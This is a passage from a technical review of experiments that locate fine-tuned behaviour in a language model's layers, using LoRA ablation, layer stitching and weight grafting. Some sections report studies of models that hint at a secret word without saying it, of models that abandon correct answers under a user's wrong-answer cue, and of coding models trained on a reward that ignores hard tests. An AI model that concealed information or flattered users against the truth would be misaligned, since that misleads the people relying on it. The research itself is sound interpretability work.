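| Both | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.757 |

The MLP updates alone produced 43%, 54% and 77% of the full gain. If RankLLaMA is similar, they would account for at least 0.3 of its NDCG gain, which is most of what the best windows achieved. The ranking of the windows still holds, because all of them ran with the same MLP updates and layers 10–18 still added more than other layers did. But the attention updates in those layers may produce much less than half of the gain on their own. Perlman and colleagues do state the condition that the MLPs are fine-tuned throughout.

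The figures for the three rerankers also suggest a different kind of redundancy, between attention and MLP updates. The loss in NDCG from removing both sets of updates exceeded the sum of the two separate losses by 0.08 for LLaMA, 0.12 for Mistral and 0.38 for Pythia. Each set can thus partly compensate for the absence of the other, although NDCG has a maximum of 1, which may account for some of the excess. When the researchers omitted attention updates from RankLLaMA, the MLP updates may have compensated for part of the loss. Some of the redundancy may therefore be real, but between attention and MLPs rather than between layers.

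The early layers of RankLLaMA may show the opposite pattern. Omitting their attention updates hurt performance, while the largest gains from keeping updates came from layers 10–18. This would make sense if the middle layers use something that the early updates produce. The missing baseline cannot explain this pattern, because it inflates the gains from keeping updates.

Nijasure and colleagues also trained rerankers with LoRA only in the MLPs, so they could test the MLP updates without removing any others. The LLaMA version scored 0.750, about 98% of its score with both MLP and attention updates. When both were trained together and the attention updates were then removed, it scored only 0.434. MLP updates can therefore account for nearly all of the task performance when trained alone, but they accounted for much less when attention was trained too.

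With updates kept only in layers 5–15, these MLP-only rerankers scored 0.668 for LLaMA, 0.556 for Mistral and 0.590 for Pythia. Which other layers helped varied by model. Adding the updates in layers 0–4 raised Pythia to 0.746 but barely changed Mistral (0.564), while adding those in layers 16–31 raised Mistral to 0.683 and Pythia only to 0.619. With updates everywhere except layers 5–15, Pythia scored 0.402, so the updates in the other 21 layers fell far short of fully replacing the missing ones.

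### Dropping every update above a boundary

Some of the LoRA updates in a fine-tuned model's upper layers may make it perform worse. *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* fine-tuned three models with LoRA in every layer, then dropped all the updates above a chosen "boundary layer" without further training. It chose the boundary by testing every possible cut-off on 500 validation examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, cut-offs between layers 15 and 20 worked best on all four tasks: answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), school maths (GSM8K), summarising dialogues (Samsum) and translating English into Chinese.

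| Llama 3.1 on the test sets | All updates | Upper updates dropped | Trained in the bottom 20 layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 73.1 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| HotpotQA, word overlap (F1) | 80.4 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 73.1 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| Samsum, word overlap (ROUGE) | 38.2 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| Samsum, rating by language models | 79.5 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 33.0 | 35.8 | 33.3 |

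Most of the changes are about one point, which on GSM8K is 16 of 1,319 problems. The paper lists 1,319 problems for both validation and test, but GSM8K was published with only one held-out set of that size, so the researchers may have chosen the cut-off using some of the problems they scored it on. Translation improved more, and the improvement also appeared at two other LoRA ranks and on text from other fields. The researchers attribute it to less overfitting. Phi-2, the smallest model, got worse at translation (from 6.4 to 5.4), but it had hardly learned the task.

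Whether scores rose depended on whether the metric penalises extra words. HotpotQA's exact-match score gives credit to any response that contains the right answer, and it rose for Llama 3.1. F1 penalises extra words, and it fell in all three models, by 1.9 points in Llama 2. Among the HotpotQA responses whose F1 fell, 56% contained the original response in full. On another dataset, where the only valid outputs were "Yes" and "No", 13% of outputs were longer than one word after the upper updates were removed, usually to explain the choice.

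The upper updates had therefore made the models answer in the brief style of the training data. Removing these updates weakened that style, which is part of the adapted behaviour. The results look like an improvement because several of the measures do not account for style or give longer answers higher scores. The upper updates were not redundant, because the lower ones did not fully replace their effect.

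Dropping all the LoRA updates above a boundary is both an omit test on the upper layers and a keep test on the lower ones. The researchers did not try the reverse, keeping only the upper updates. They also did not report the models' scores before fine-tuning. Two of the three models were chat or instruction-following models that could probably already do some of these tasks, so it is unclear how much the lower updates contributed.

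This result seems to conflict with the adapter experiments, in which the last layers mattered most. One difference is that the models in those experiments had a newly trained classifier or output matrix, which depended on the last adapters for suitable input. In a model that keeps its original output matrix, the upper layers produce states the matrix can use even without their LoRA updates.

### A reasoning model with the smallest possible updates

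Much later layers stood out in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained LoRA updates of rank one, the minimum, for the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three benchmarks, the updates together still recovered 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

The researchers turned off the LoRA updates one layer at a time and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. Within layers, the updates to the MLP's gate matrix, which controls how much of the MLP's computation gets through, were the strongest on average.

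KL divergence measures any change in the model's predictions, good or bad. If a layer's update makes the model begin a sentence with "Wait" instead of "Hmm", turning it off could produce a large divergence without changing any answers. Layer 62 also has almost no layers after it that could compensate for the change. Ward and colleagues did not measure benchmark scores layer by layer, so these four layers may or may not be the ones that make the model better at maths.

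They did measure benchmark scores after turning off all the attention updates or all the MLP updates. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 83.4% and the adapted model 91.0%. The adapted model scored 90.0% without the attention updates and 84.4% without the MLP updates. These separate losses of 1.0 and 6.6 points add up to the 7.6-point loss from removing both.

On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 7 and the adapted model solved 15. The adapted model solved 11 without the attention updates and only 4 without the MLP updates. These separate losses of 4 and 11 problems add up to almost twice the 8 lost when both sets of updates were removed. The interaction is therefore negative, as if the attention updates helped only when the MLP updates were present. It was also negative on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.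 The numbers of problems are small, but neither result resembles the mutual compensation in the rerankers.

### An update that hides an answer

Undoing LoRA updates can also strengthen the behaviour an experimenter is measuring. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, language models that learn to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. They trained each oracle on a model that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Each oracle became worse at naming that model's secret word.

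To find the cause, the researchers tested five oracles, each a copy of Qwen3-8B with LoRA. They divided the 36 layers into six ranges of six and turned off the LoRA updates in one range at a time by setting the B matrices to zero. They then measured the probability each oracle gave the secret word, using 20 examples per oracle. Turning off the updates in layers 18–23 multiplied this probability by 1.5 to 3.0 in every oracle. Turning them off in layers 12–17 had a similar but less consistent effect, and in the last twelve layers it made less difference. Turning them off in layers 6–11 lowered the probability by a third to a half, and in layers 0–5 it reduced the probability to almost nothing.

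Turning off the updates in every layer also reduced it to almost nothing. The middle-layer updates therefore suppress an answer that the oracle can give only because of its other updates. A single measure combines at least two learned behaviours, one that helps the oracle answer and one that hides this particular word, and a layer can affect the two in opposite directions.

The early updates probably do not process the other model's vectors, which enter the oracle at layer 18, so layers 0–5 handle only the text of the question and answer. The researchers looked for the secret word where the oracle's stock answer normally places it, so an oracle that can no longer produce that answer would score close to zero regardless of what it had extracted from the vectors.

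Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that updates specific to these oracles cause the blind spot, but they did not undo the updates in the same layers of an oracle without the blind spot. If the probability rose there too, the middle-layer updates might make any oracle more cautious.

### Task, module or measure

| Study | Layers in model | Updates tested | Measure | Most important layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
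| Perlman and colleagues | 32 | Attention | Ranking | 10–18, also 29 |
| Nijasure and colleagues | 32 | MLP | Ranking | 5–15 |
| *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* | 32 | All | Task scores | Below 15–20 |
| Ward and colleagues | 64 | All | KL divergence | 44–46 and 62 |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | 36 | All | Probability of a word | 0–5 to answer, 18–23 to hide the word |

These studies differ in too many ways for the table to show which difference matters. An experiment that changes only the measure is more useful. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play a text game about household tasks. The training examples also followed a hidden rule of checking the inventory just before the winning move. They then ran keep tests on 60 games.

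| Updates kept | Games won | Games won while following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| Layers 0–8 | 48% | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 | 50% | 48% |
| MLP only | 92% | 92% |
| Attention only | 77% | 7% |

The LoRA updates in layers 9–18 were nearly enough to win, but the rule held in only 63% of the games won with them, against 97% of the games won with the updates in layers 19–27. The adapted behaviour therefore appears to be in the middle of the model when measured by wins, but near the top when measured by how often the winning games followed the rule. This fits the boundary study, in which the upper updates affected the form of the answer more than its content.

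The two behaviours also differ in how the spans combine. Measured against the base model, which won between 10% and 16% of comparable games, the three spans' separate gains in wins add up to nearly twice the gain from the whole LoRA. That suggests the spans can partly replace one another, although some of the excess must arise because win rates cannot exceed 100%. For the rule, the separate gains add up to 100 points and the actual gain is 90, so there can be little redundancy between the spans. These tests avoid the RankLLaMA study's missing-baseline problem because every update outside the kept span was off.

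The choice of module has a less consistent effect. Attention updates alone did better than MLP updates alone in all three jointly trained rerankers, but worse in the reasoning model and the text game. Ranking passages requires comparing the words of a query with those of a document, which attention is well suited to do. Switching from attention to MLP updates does not seem to move the important layers very far, since the regions found in rerankers (layers 10–18 and 5–15) overlap. Mistral and Pythia differed from each other at least as much on the same task with the same kind of update.

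There is less direct evidence about how the task affects which layers matter. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained the same 24-layer model with the same LoRA settings on each of four datasets (Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue) and listed the seven most important layers for each. On average, two lists shared 39.5% of their combined layers, compared with about 18% for random lists. Only layers 0–2 appeared in all four.

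However, Zuo and colleagues ranked the layers by intervening on the outputs of whole attention parts and MLPs rather than by reverting the LoRA updates. Their scores therefore also reflect damage to what the base model already did. When they zeroed the same parts in the base model, without LoRA, they got a similar ranking (a rank correlation of 0.63 for the same LoRA settings, and up to 0.89 for others). The four lists may differ mainly because Chinese text and computer code relied on different layers before fine-tuning.

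In a further experiment, Zuo and colleagues measured how much each part of the model contributed to the change in its predictions. Their LoRA changed only attention weights. They ran the model with the LoRA updates off, recorded the output of one attention component or MLP, and substituted it for the same component's output in the adapted model. MLPs accounted for 62–64% of the total effect on the model's predictions, although no MLP had an update. The attention updates changed the residual stream, and the unmodified MLPs then turned that change into a different prediction. In all these comparisons, turning off updates therefore finds the weights that training changed to produce a behaviour, but much of the computation may take place in components that training did not change.

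## Exchanging layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version

A base model and its fully fine-tuned version have the same architecture, so experimenters can combine layers from both, even though full fine-tuning leaves no separate update to switch off. The usual hybrid joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other and passes the residual stream between them unchanged. Researchers call this stitching. It works because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, so both models represent text in much the same way.

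A hybrid can show whether the fine-tuned upper layers produce a behaviour without the fine-tuned lower ones. Suppose a model fine-tuned to answer in JSON stops doing so when an experimenter reverts its upper layers to the base model's. Those layers may have learned to write JSON whatever input they receive, or they may have learned to respond to a signal that the fine-tuned lower layers add to the residual stream. To find out which, the experimenter puts the fine-tuned upper layers on top of the base model's lower layers and checks whether the hybrid answers in JSON.

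### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026) quantified this comparison in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. The test gives the same prompt to a base model B and its fine-tuned version D, and each picks its most probable next token. As long as they pick the same token, the test appends it to the text and both continue. At the first disagreement, D's choice becomes the target t⁺ and B's choice becomes the comparator t⁻. The score Y is the logit of t⁺ minus the logit of t⁻, where a logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

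Zhou then splits both models at the same depth, about 60% of the way up. In a 32-layer model, this puts 19 layers below the boundary and 13 above. U stands for the state that the lower layers produce and L for the upper layers, which gives four combinations:

| | Base upper layers | Fine-tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | Y(U_B, L_B) | Y(U_B, L_D) |
| Fine-tuned lower layers | Y(U_D, L_B) | Y(U_D, L_D) |

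Moving from left to right in a row replaces the base model's upper layers with the fine-tuned ones. The effect of that replacement is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) on the base model's state, and

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) on the descendant's own state.

The difference between them is

C = Δ_D − Δ_B.

If C is near zero, the fine-tuned upper layers have as much effect on the base model's state as on the state they were trained with. If C is positive, they have more effect on the state they were trained with. In a strict chain, they would have no effect on base states, so Δ_B would be 0 and C would equal Δ_D.

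### C is the removal interaction with its sign reversed

The same four cells give the interaction between removing the early change and removing the late one. Starting from the full descendant, the losses are

E(early) = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_D)

E(late) = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

E(both) = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B).

The interaction I is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

I = Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) = −C.

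A positive C is therefore a negative interaction, which means that the early and late changes depend on each other. If they were backups for each other, the interaction I would be positive and C would be negative. In the terms of the LoRA experiments, Δ_D is the omit loss of the late change and Δ_B is its keep gain.

The formula is symmetrical, so a positive C also means that the early change has a larger effect when the fine-tuned upper layers follow it. C therefore cannot show which change depends on the other. It also treats all the layers on one side of the boundary as a single part, so it cannot show whether two layers below the boundary can substitute for each other.

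Zhou's score has an advantage over accuracy here because it is a difference in logits, which has no threshold or ceiling. Small contributions that simply add up should therefore give a C of about zero.

### Seven descendants of one base model

OpenMath2 is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on solutions to maths problems. On maths prompts, its upper layers raised the target's margin by 3.430 logits when they received the base model's state and by 3.275 when they received OpenMath2's own, so C was −0.154, which Zhou could not distinguish from zero. The fine-tuned upper layers therefore have a large effect that is about the same with or without the fine-tuned lower layers.

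Zhou then ran the test on seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B with the same 1,400 prompts, which cover facts, reasoning, formatting, conversation and safety. The three Tulu 3 models come from successive stages of one training process, which uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning (RL).

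| Descendant | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | +1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tulu 3 after RL | +2.20 |

The six descendants other than OpenMath2 all depend to some extent on their own early layers, but further training does not always produce this dependence. Zhou also trained two models from the same base, one on code and one on biomedical text. Both got better at predicting new text of the kind they were trained on, but on the 1,400 prompts C was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's C reached +0.28.

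The ranking is harder to interpret than the signs. C is measured in logits, not as a fraction of the total change, so it can grow from one Tulu stage to the next simply because the model has moved further from its base. The seven values also come from different tokens, because each descendant first disagrees with the base model in different places. The models differ in training data and methods too, so OpenMath2's low value may have nothing to do with maths.

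### Instruction-tuned models from five families

C was also positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Zhou tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. It ranged from +1.25 for Llama 3.1 to +2.53 for Mistral 7B. On average, the fine-tuned upper layers added 0.759 logits on the base model's state and 2.439 on the fine-tuned model's state, so C was +1.680. The late change kept about 31% of its effect without the early one, so its effect depends partly on the early change.

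Counting how often the target token ranks first gives a similar result. On the descendant's own state, installing the fine-tuned upper layers moved the target token into first place in 51.3% of cases. The complete descendant always ranks that token first, since it is the descendant's own choice, so in the other 48.7% the token must already have been first with the fine-tuned lower layers and the base model's upper layers. On the base model's state, installing the fine-tuned upper layers moved it into first place in 22.3% of cases. The early change was therefore enough by itself for about half of the tokens and the late change for about a fifth, while nearly a third needed both.

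Zhou repeated the test with the boundary at seven depths. C averaged +1.80 with the boundary halfway up, +1.15 at 80% of the depth and +0.34 when only the last layer was above it. If only one late layer depended on the early change, C would stay level until the boundary passed that layer and then drop to zero. The gradual decline suggests that many of the upper layers respond to changes below them.

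The size of C depends partly on where Zhou measured it. The total difference between the two models is the sum of the effect of the late change alone, the effect of the early change alone, and C. Choosing tokens on which the models disagree selects cases where that sum is large, which tends to inflate all three terms. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, only 3% remained. The dependence therefore occurs mainly where the models disagree, and it would be much smaller over all the words they write. But the selection rule does not force C to be positive, since OpenMath2's C was negative under the same rule.

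### The same answers, requested in two ways

Because the released models differ in so many ways, Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Each training example had a short problem and an answer in one of four forms: plain, JSON, XML (another data format) or spelled backwards. One model was trained on requests for the form in ordinary language, and the other on requests that used an invented code, such as "::DAX::". The problems, correct responses, LoRA settings and number of training steps were identical. Zhou ran the experiment three times each with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the trained models answered nearly every new problem in the requested form.

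| Base model | C, ordinary request | C, invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The invented codes raised C in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Zhou's explanation is that a base model can already interpret a request for JSON, so its lower layers produce something the fine-tuned upper layers can use. The codes are new to the base model, so fine-tuning has to train the lower layers to interpret them, and the upper layers come to depend on that. Two models can therefore give the same answers while dividing the computation between their layers quite differently.

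However, five of the six Llama values are negative. In those runs, the late change had a larger effect on the base model's state than on the fine-tuned model's state, as would happen if the early and late changes could partly replace each other. For Llama, then, the codes mostly reduced an overlap between the two halves and produced a net dependence in only one run. The Qwen figure is also sensitive to the comparator, which here was the wrong token to which the base model gave the highest logit. When Zhou used the logit of the correct token alone, the average difference fell to 2.15 for Qwen, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero (0.06 to 5.05). For Llama, it hardly changed (4.13).

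### One model, three judgments

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) found that where fine-tuned behaviour is computed can vary within a single model. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Performance was measured by d′, which is 0 when a model's answers do not separate the two classes, positive when they separate them correctly and negative when they tend to reverse them. For two 32-layer models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, Laubrock joined the lower layers of either the base or the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version to the upper layers of the other. The numbers in brackets show how many layers came from the version that supplied the lower layers.

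| Task and model | Base | SFT | Base below, SFT above | SFT below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats, Apertus | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.27 (8) | −0.31 (8), −0.70 (16) |
| Short chats, OLMo 2 | −0.07 | +0.38 | +0.10 (4) | −0.07 (8), +0.27 (16) |
| Textbook summaries, Apertus | +0.43 | −0.04 | +0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
| Textbook summaries, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |
| Negated statements, Apertus | −0.87 | +4.15 | +4.15 (8), −0.94 (16) | +1.21 (8), +4.15 (12) |
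| Negated statements, OLMo 2 | +0.63 | +3.20 | +3.76 (8), +0.38 (16) | – |

On the short chats, replacing the first 8 layers of the Apertus SFT model with base layers was enough to restore the base model's behaviour. But the first 8 SFT layers did not produce the new behaviour when followed by base layers; that took the first 16. With the boundary at layer 8, the lower SFT layers alone lowered d′ by 0.08 and the upper ones alone by 0.04, compared with 0.50 for the full SFT model. Most of the effect therefore needed both sets of SFT layers. An experimenter who only restored base layers would conclude that the behaviour was in the first 8 layers, when those layers were necessary but far from sufficient.

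The textbook summaries gave a different result with the same model and boundary. The first 8 SFT layers alone lowered d′ by 0.93, about twice as much as all the SFT layers together, and the upper SFT layers restored part of the loss. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers alone produced nearly the full effect. For the negated statements, the first 8 layers could keep their base weights without any loss, and the important changes were in layers 9–16. An interaction is hard to calculate for Apertus on this task because d′ cannot exceed 4.15 with 300 pairs of statements.

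Laubrock also exchanged the residual stream at selected tokens instead of all of them. For the authorship question, exchanging the states of the text's tokens at layer 16 changed almost nothing in either model. Exchanging the states of the tokens after the text, which hold the question and the prompt for an answer, transferred much or all of the difference between the models. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used information about the text when it reached the question, while hardly changing the information that the middle layers passed on.

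### Swapping a block in the middle

Swapping layers at a single boundary only separates the bottom of a model from the top, so finding a region in the middle requires trying several boundaries or swapping that region directly. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) did both with a 64-layer model that writes programs for coding competitions. They started from one SFT model and trained two versions by reinforcement learning. The strict reward required a program to pass every test, while the loose one ignored the tests with large inputs, which slow programs fail. The model trained with the loose reward wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory. The researchers swapped layers between these two fine-tuned models, so the experiment located the effect of changing the reward.

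Exchanging the first 16 or the last 16 layers barely changed the number of programs that timed out. Exchanging layers 24–31 moved it about halfway to the other model's level, and exchanging layers 16–47 moved it all the way or slightly beyond. The stitched models remained competent and solved 32.8% to 37.4% of the hard problems.

If the layers' effects are additive, each of the eight layers in the core accounts for about three times as much of the difference as each of the 24 layers around it. Zheng and colleagues did not swap those 24 layers without the core, so it is unclear whether they have an effect on their own or only together with the core.

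As in Frames2LoRA, the size of a layer's weight changes was a poor predictor of the effect of exchanging that layer. Every layer from 2 to 63 had changed by a similar amount, including the outer layers whose exchange made almost no difference.

### Grafting weights at single tokens

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) exchanged weights by token as well as by layer. They fine-tuned four small models on invented facts about films, then had the base model complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They swapped in the fine-tuned weights while the model processed a chosen token, then restored the base weights for the next token. Attention at later tokens could still draw on what the fine-tuned weights had computed.

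Using the fine-tuned weights only for the actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly the full performance of the fine-tuned model. Using them only for all the other tokens gave almost no correct answers, even when any of the model's five most probable tokens could count as its answer. Nief and colleagues conclude that the model can either attach a new fact to the name when it reads the name or look the fact up at the last token. In some cases one of these routes was enough, which would make each a backup for the other.

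However, the evidence for backups is strong only in GPT-2 XL. In the other three models, Gemma, Llama and Pythia, using the fine-tuned weights for every token except the last also gave almost no correct answers, even though those tokens included the name. Attaching the fact to the name can hardly have been enough in those models. GPT-2 XL still did fairly well in this test. Each route alone also worked less well when Nief and colleagues trained the models more gently, or on real Wikipedia articles about new films.

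Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models to find out which layers the lookup at the last token depends on. A model that learns that actor A starred with actor B often cannot answer the question the other way round. This let them train one model that had learned the form of the task but not the tested facts, and another that had learned both. In Gemma and Llama, they recovered most of the performance by moving only the feed-forward networks and the matrices that write attention's output to the residual stream from the top quarter of the second model into the first, at the last token only. Here the late change works in a model that lacks the early changes specific to the fact, as long as the model's attention has already learned the task.

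In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single attention heads and single feed-forward neurons, one at a time, from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model. They measured how far each change moved a middle-layer state towards the direction that represents an instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. The weights with the largest effect were mostly those of neurons in early layers. When they copied activations instead, heads in the middle layers stood out. These heads seem to collect a signal that the early neurons produce, which is why a head can look important even if fine-tuning has put little of the behaviour into its weights.

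The comparison slightly favours neurons, because Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four matrices. The early neurons also behaved like the toy model of small shares with a threshold. Switching off a fairly small group of them made the behaviour collapse abruptly, though no single neuron accounted for it.

### Swapping attention patterns

An experimenter can also exchange attention patterns, which a model computes using its weights, instead of the weights themselves. An attention pattern is the set of numbers that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, exchanged these patterns to explain why models give up correct answers under social pressure. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong, and measured how much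 the cue raised the probability of B. This effect grew between the DPO and RL stages in 12 of 13 tests.

For Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt. They swapped the patterns in only six middle layers (10–15 in Tulu, 12–17 in OLMo) and computed everything else with the checkpoint's own weights. The swap moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. It worked in both directions, and answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

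Any large disturbance might change how a model responds to a cue, so Gupta and colleagues made the same swap in random sets of layers. They had decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers should move the effect more than twice as far as swapping the best random set. This held in OLMo but not in Tulu, where some of the random sets moved the effect by 63% to 74%. Those sets included layer 17, which has a head important for following cues. The researchers then drew 20 new sets for each model, leaving out the middle layers and any layers with known cue-following heads. None moved the effect by as much as 30%. This second round shows that the result depends on which layers are swapped, but they designed it after seeing why the first had failed in Tulu.

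In Tulu, layers 10–15 and sets containing layer 17 each account for about two thirds of the difference. The two shares add up to more than 100%, possibly because the two regions are successive steps in one computation. Like any restored activation, a donor's pattern in layer 17 already reflects what its layers 10–15 have done. Redundancy could also explain the total, but this explanation is simpler.

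Gupta and colleagues also exchanged weights between the base model and the SFT version of Tulu. They copied the base model's query and output weights for six cue-following heads into the SFT model. This barely changed how often the model followed cues (0.81 to 0.82, against 0.80 before). Copying the first 12 SFT layers into the base model raised the base model's cue-following rate from 0.21 to 0.90. Much of that increase probably reflects the more basic skill of answering questions in a chat format, since accuracy without cues also rose, from 3% to 72%. A model has to answer correctly before a cue can change its answer from right to wrong. But the result shows that changes to the early layers can produce a complex behaviour even when the 20 layers above them have base weights.

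### States that neither model produces

The upper layers of a hybrid receive states that neither model produces when run normally. A hybrid can therefore fail because these states mislead the upper layers (spoofing), as well as because information is missing. Zhou ruled out one source of spoofing, a rotation of the whole representation during fine-tuning. Correcting for the best-fitting rotation barely changed C, from +1.609 to +1.615.

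C could still be positive because the hybrids are disrupted. Suppose both are so disrupted that they prefer neither token and their scores are 0. Then Δ_B and Δ_D equal the base model's and the descendant's margins for their own tokens, and C is positive whenever the descendant's margin is larger. The hybrids in the five-family test were not that disrupted, since the one with fine-tuned lower layers ranked the descendant's token first about half the time. But the other hybrid did show signs of disruption. Putting fine-tuned upper layers on the base model's state changed the first choice in 48.6% of cases, and in more than half of those the new choice was not the descendant's token. Most of these must be tokens that neither model would have chosen.

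Stitching can also produce behaviour that neither original model shows. Of the 36 hybrids Laubrock tested on the textbook summaries, 10 had a d′ reliably outside the range between the base and SFT models. This does not always happen. On a factual task where fine-tuning had barely changed performance, only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range. However, the models were good at the factual task and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

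If a hybrid reproduces a behaviour, the transplanted weights are enough to produce it in that host. This does not show that the fine-tuned model computes the behaviour in those layers, because the host's own layers may compute most of it from the changed input they receive. A hybrid can also score well without working in the same way as either parent. When Laubrock gave the Apertus base model only the first layer of the SFT model, its d′ on the summaries rose from +0.43 to +0.73, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04.

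## Training a behaviour into only some layers

An experimenter can also freeze most of a model's layers, fine-tune the rest, and see whether the model learns the behaviour. If it does, changing only those layers is enough to produce it. But ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so it may put the behaviour in different ones.

In the toy model of small shares, three layers trained together each contribute 2 to a total score of 6. If the experimenter trains only one of them, training can keep strengthening that layer until it contributes all 6. Each layer would therefore pass the threshold of 3 when trained alone, even though it would fail a keep test in the jointly trained model, where it contributes only 2.

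Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out when other layers can make up for a frozen one. Let g_ℓ be the gradient of the loss for layer ℓ at the start of training, which determines how strongly training pushes on that layer, and let R stand for all the other layers. Once training has done as well as it can with R alone, the push that remains on ℓ is

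g_ℓ − H_ℓR H_RR⁻¹ g_R.

H contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its block H_ℓR measures how much changes in the other layers alter the gradient for ℓ. If the formula gives zero, the other layers have made up for everything ℓ could have contributed, so freezing ℓ does not raise the loss, even though ordinary training would have begun by changing ℓ. The formula treats the loss as quadratic, which is realistic only for small changes to the weights.

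### Training one layer at a time

In *Dominant-Layer ZO*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B separately on three tasks: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event (COPA), and answering questions about a passage. With ordinary gradient-based training, most layers improved the model when trained alone, and no layer was consistently the best.

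Training one layer can be enough to produce a new behaviour because every later layer receives what that layer adds to the residual stream. The later layers keep their base weights, but their input changes, so they may do much of the computation behind the new behaviour. A late layer has fewer layers after it, so it has to produce most of the effect itself.

Yu and colleagues also tried zeroth-order optimisation, which saves memory by estimating the gradient from the loss alone. It shifts the weights θ slightly in a random direction z, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

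estimated gradient = z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε,

where ε is the size of the shift. With this method, only 4 of the 32 layers improved the model on COPA. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, did best on all three tasks. Over nine tasks, training layer 1 alone gave an average score of 72.4, against 71.9 for training every layer by the same method and 51.3 for no training. Ordinary training of every layer reached 81.4.

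Yu and colleagues attribute layer 1's advantage to its early position and to a few extremely large activations that first appear there. Both make random shifts in the layer's weights affect the loss more, which gives the method a clearer signal. The same model can thus seem to have one important layer or many, depending on the training method. The layer that learns best alone is also not always the one that matters most after joint training. When Yu and colleagues trained all the layers by the zeroth-order method and then kept the changes in only one, the best layer varied by task.

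### The case for the middle layers

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) conclude that effective alignment is "architecturally localized rather than distributed", and that the middle layers are the best place to train it. They compared the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

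The largest differences were in the top layers. In the 32B model, the CKA similarity between base and SFT states stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13B model, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. Neither result shows that the behaviour is computed in the top layers, because the state at the last layer reflects the changes in every layer below it, and the weight measure leaves out the MLPs.

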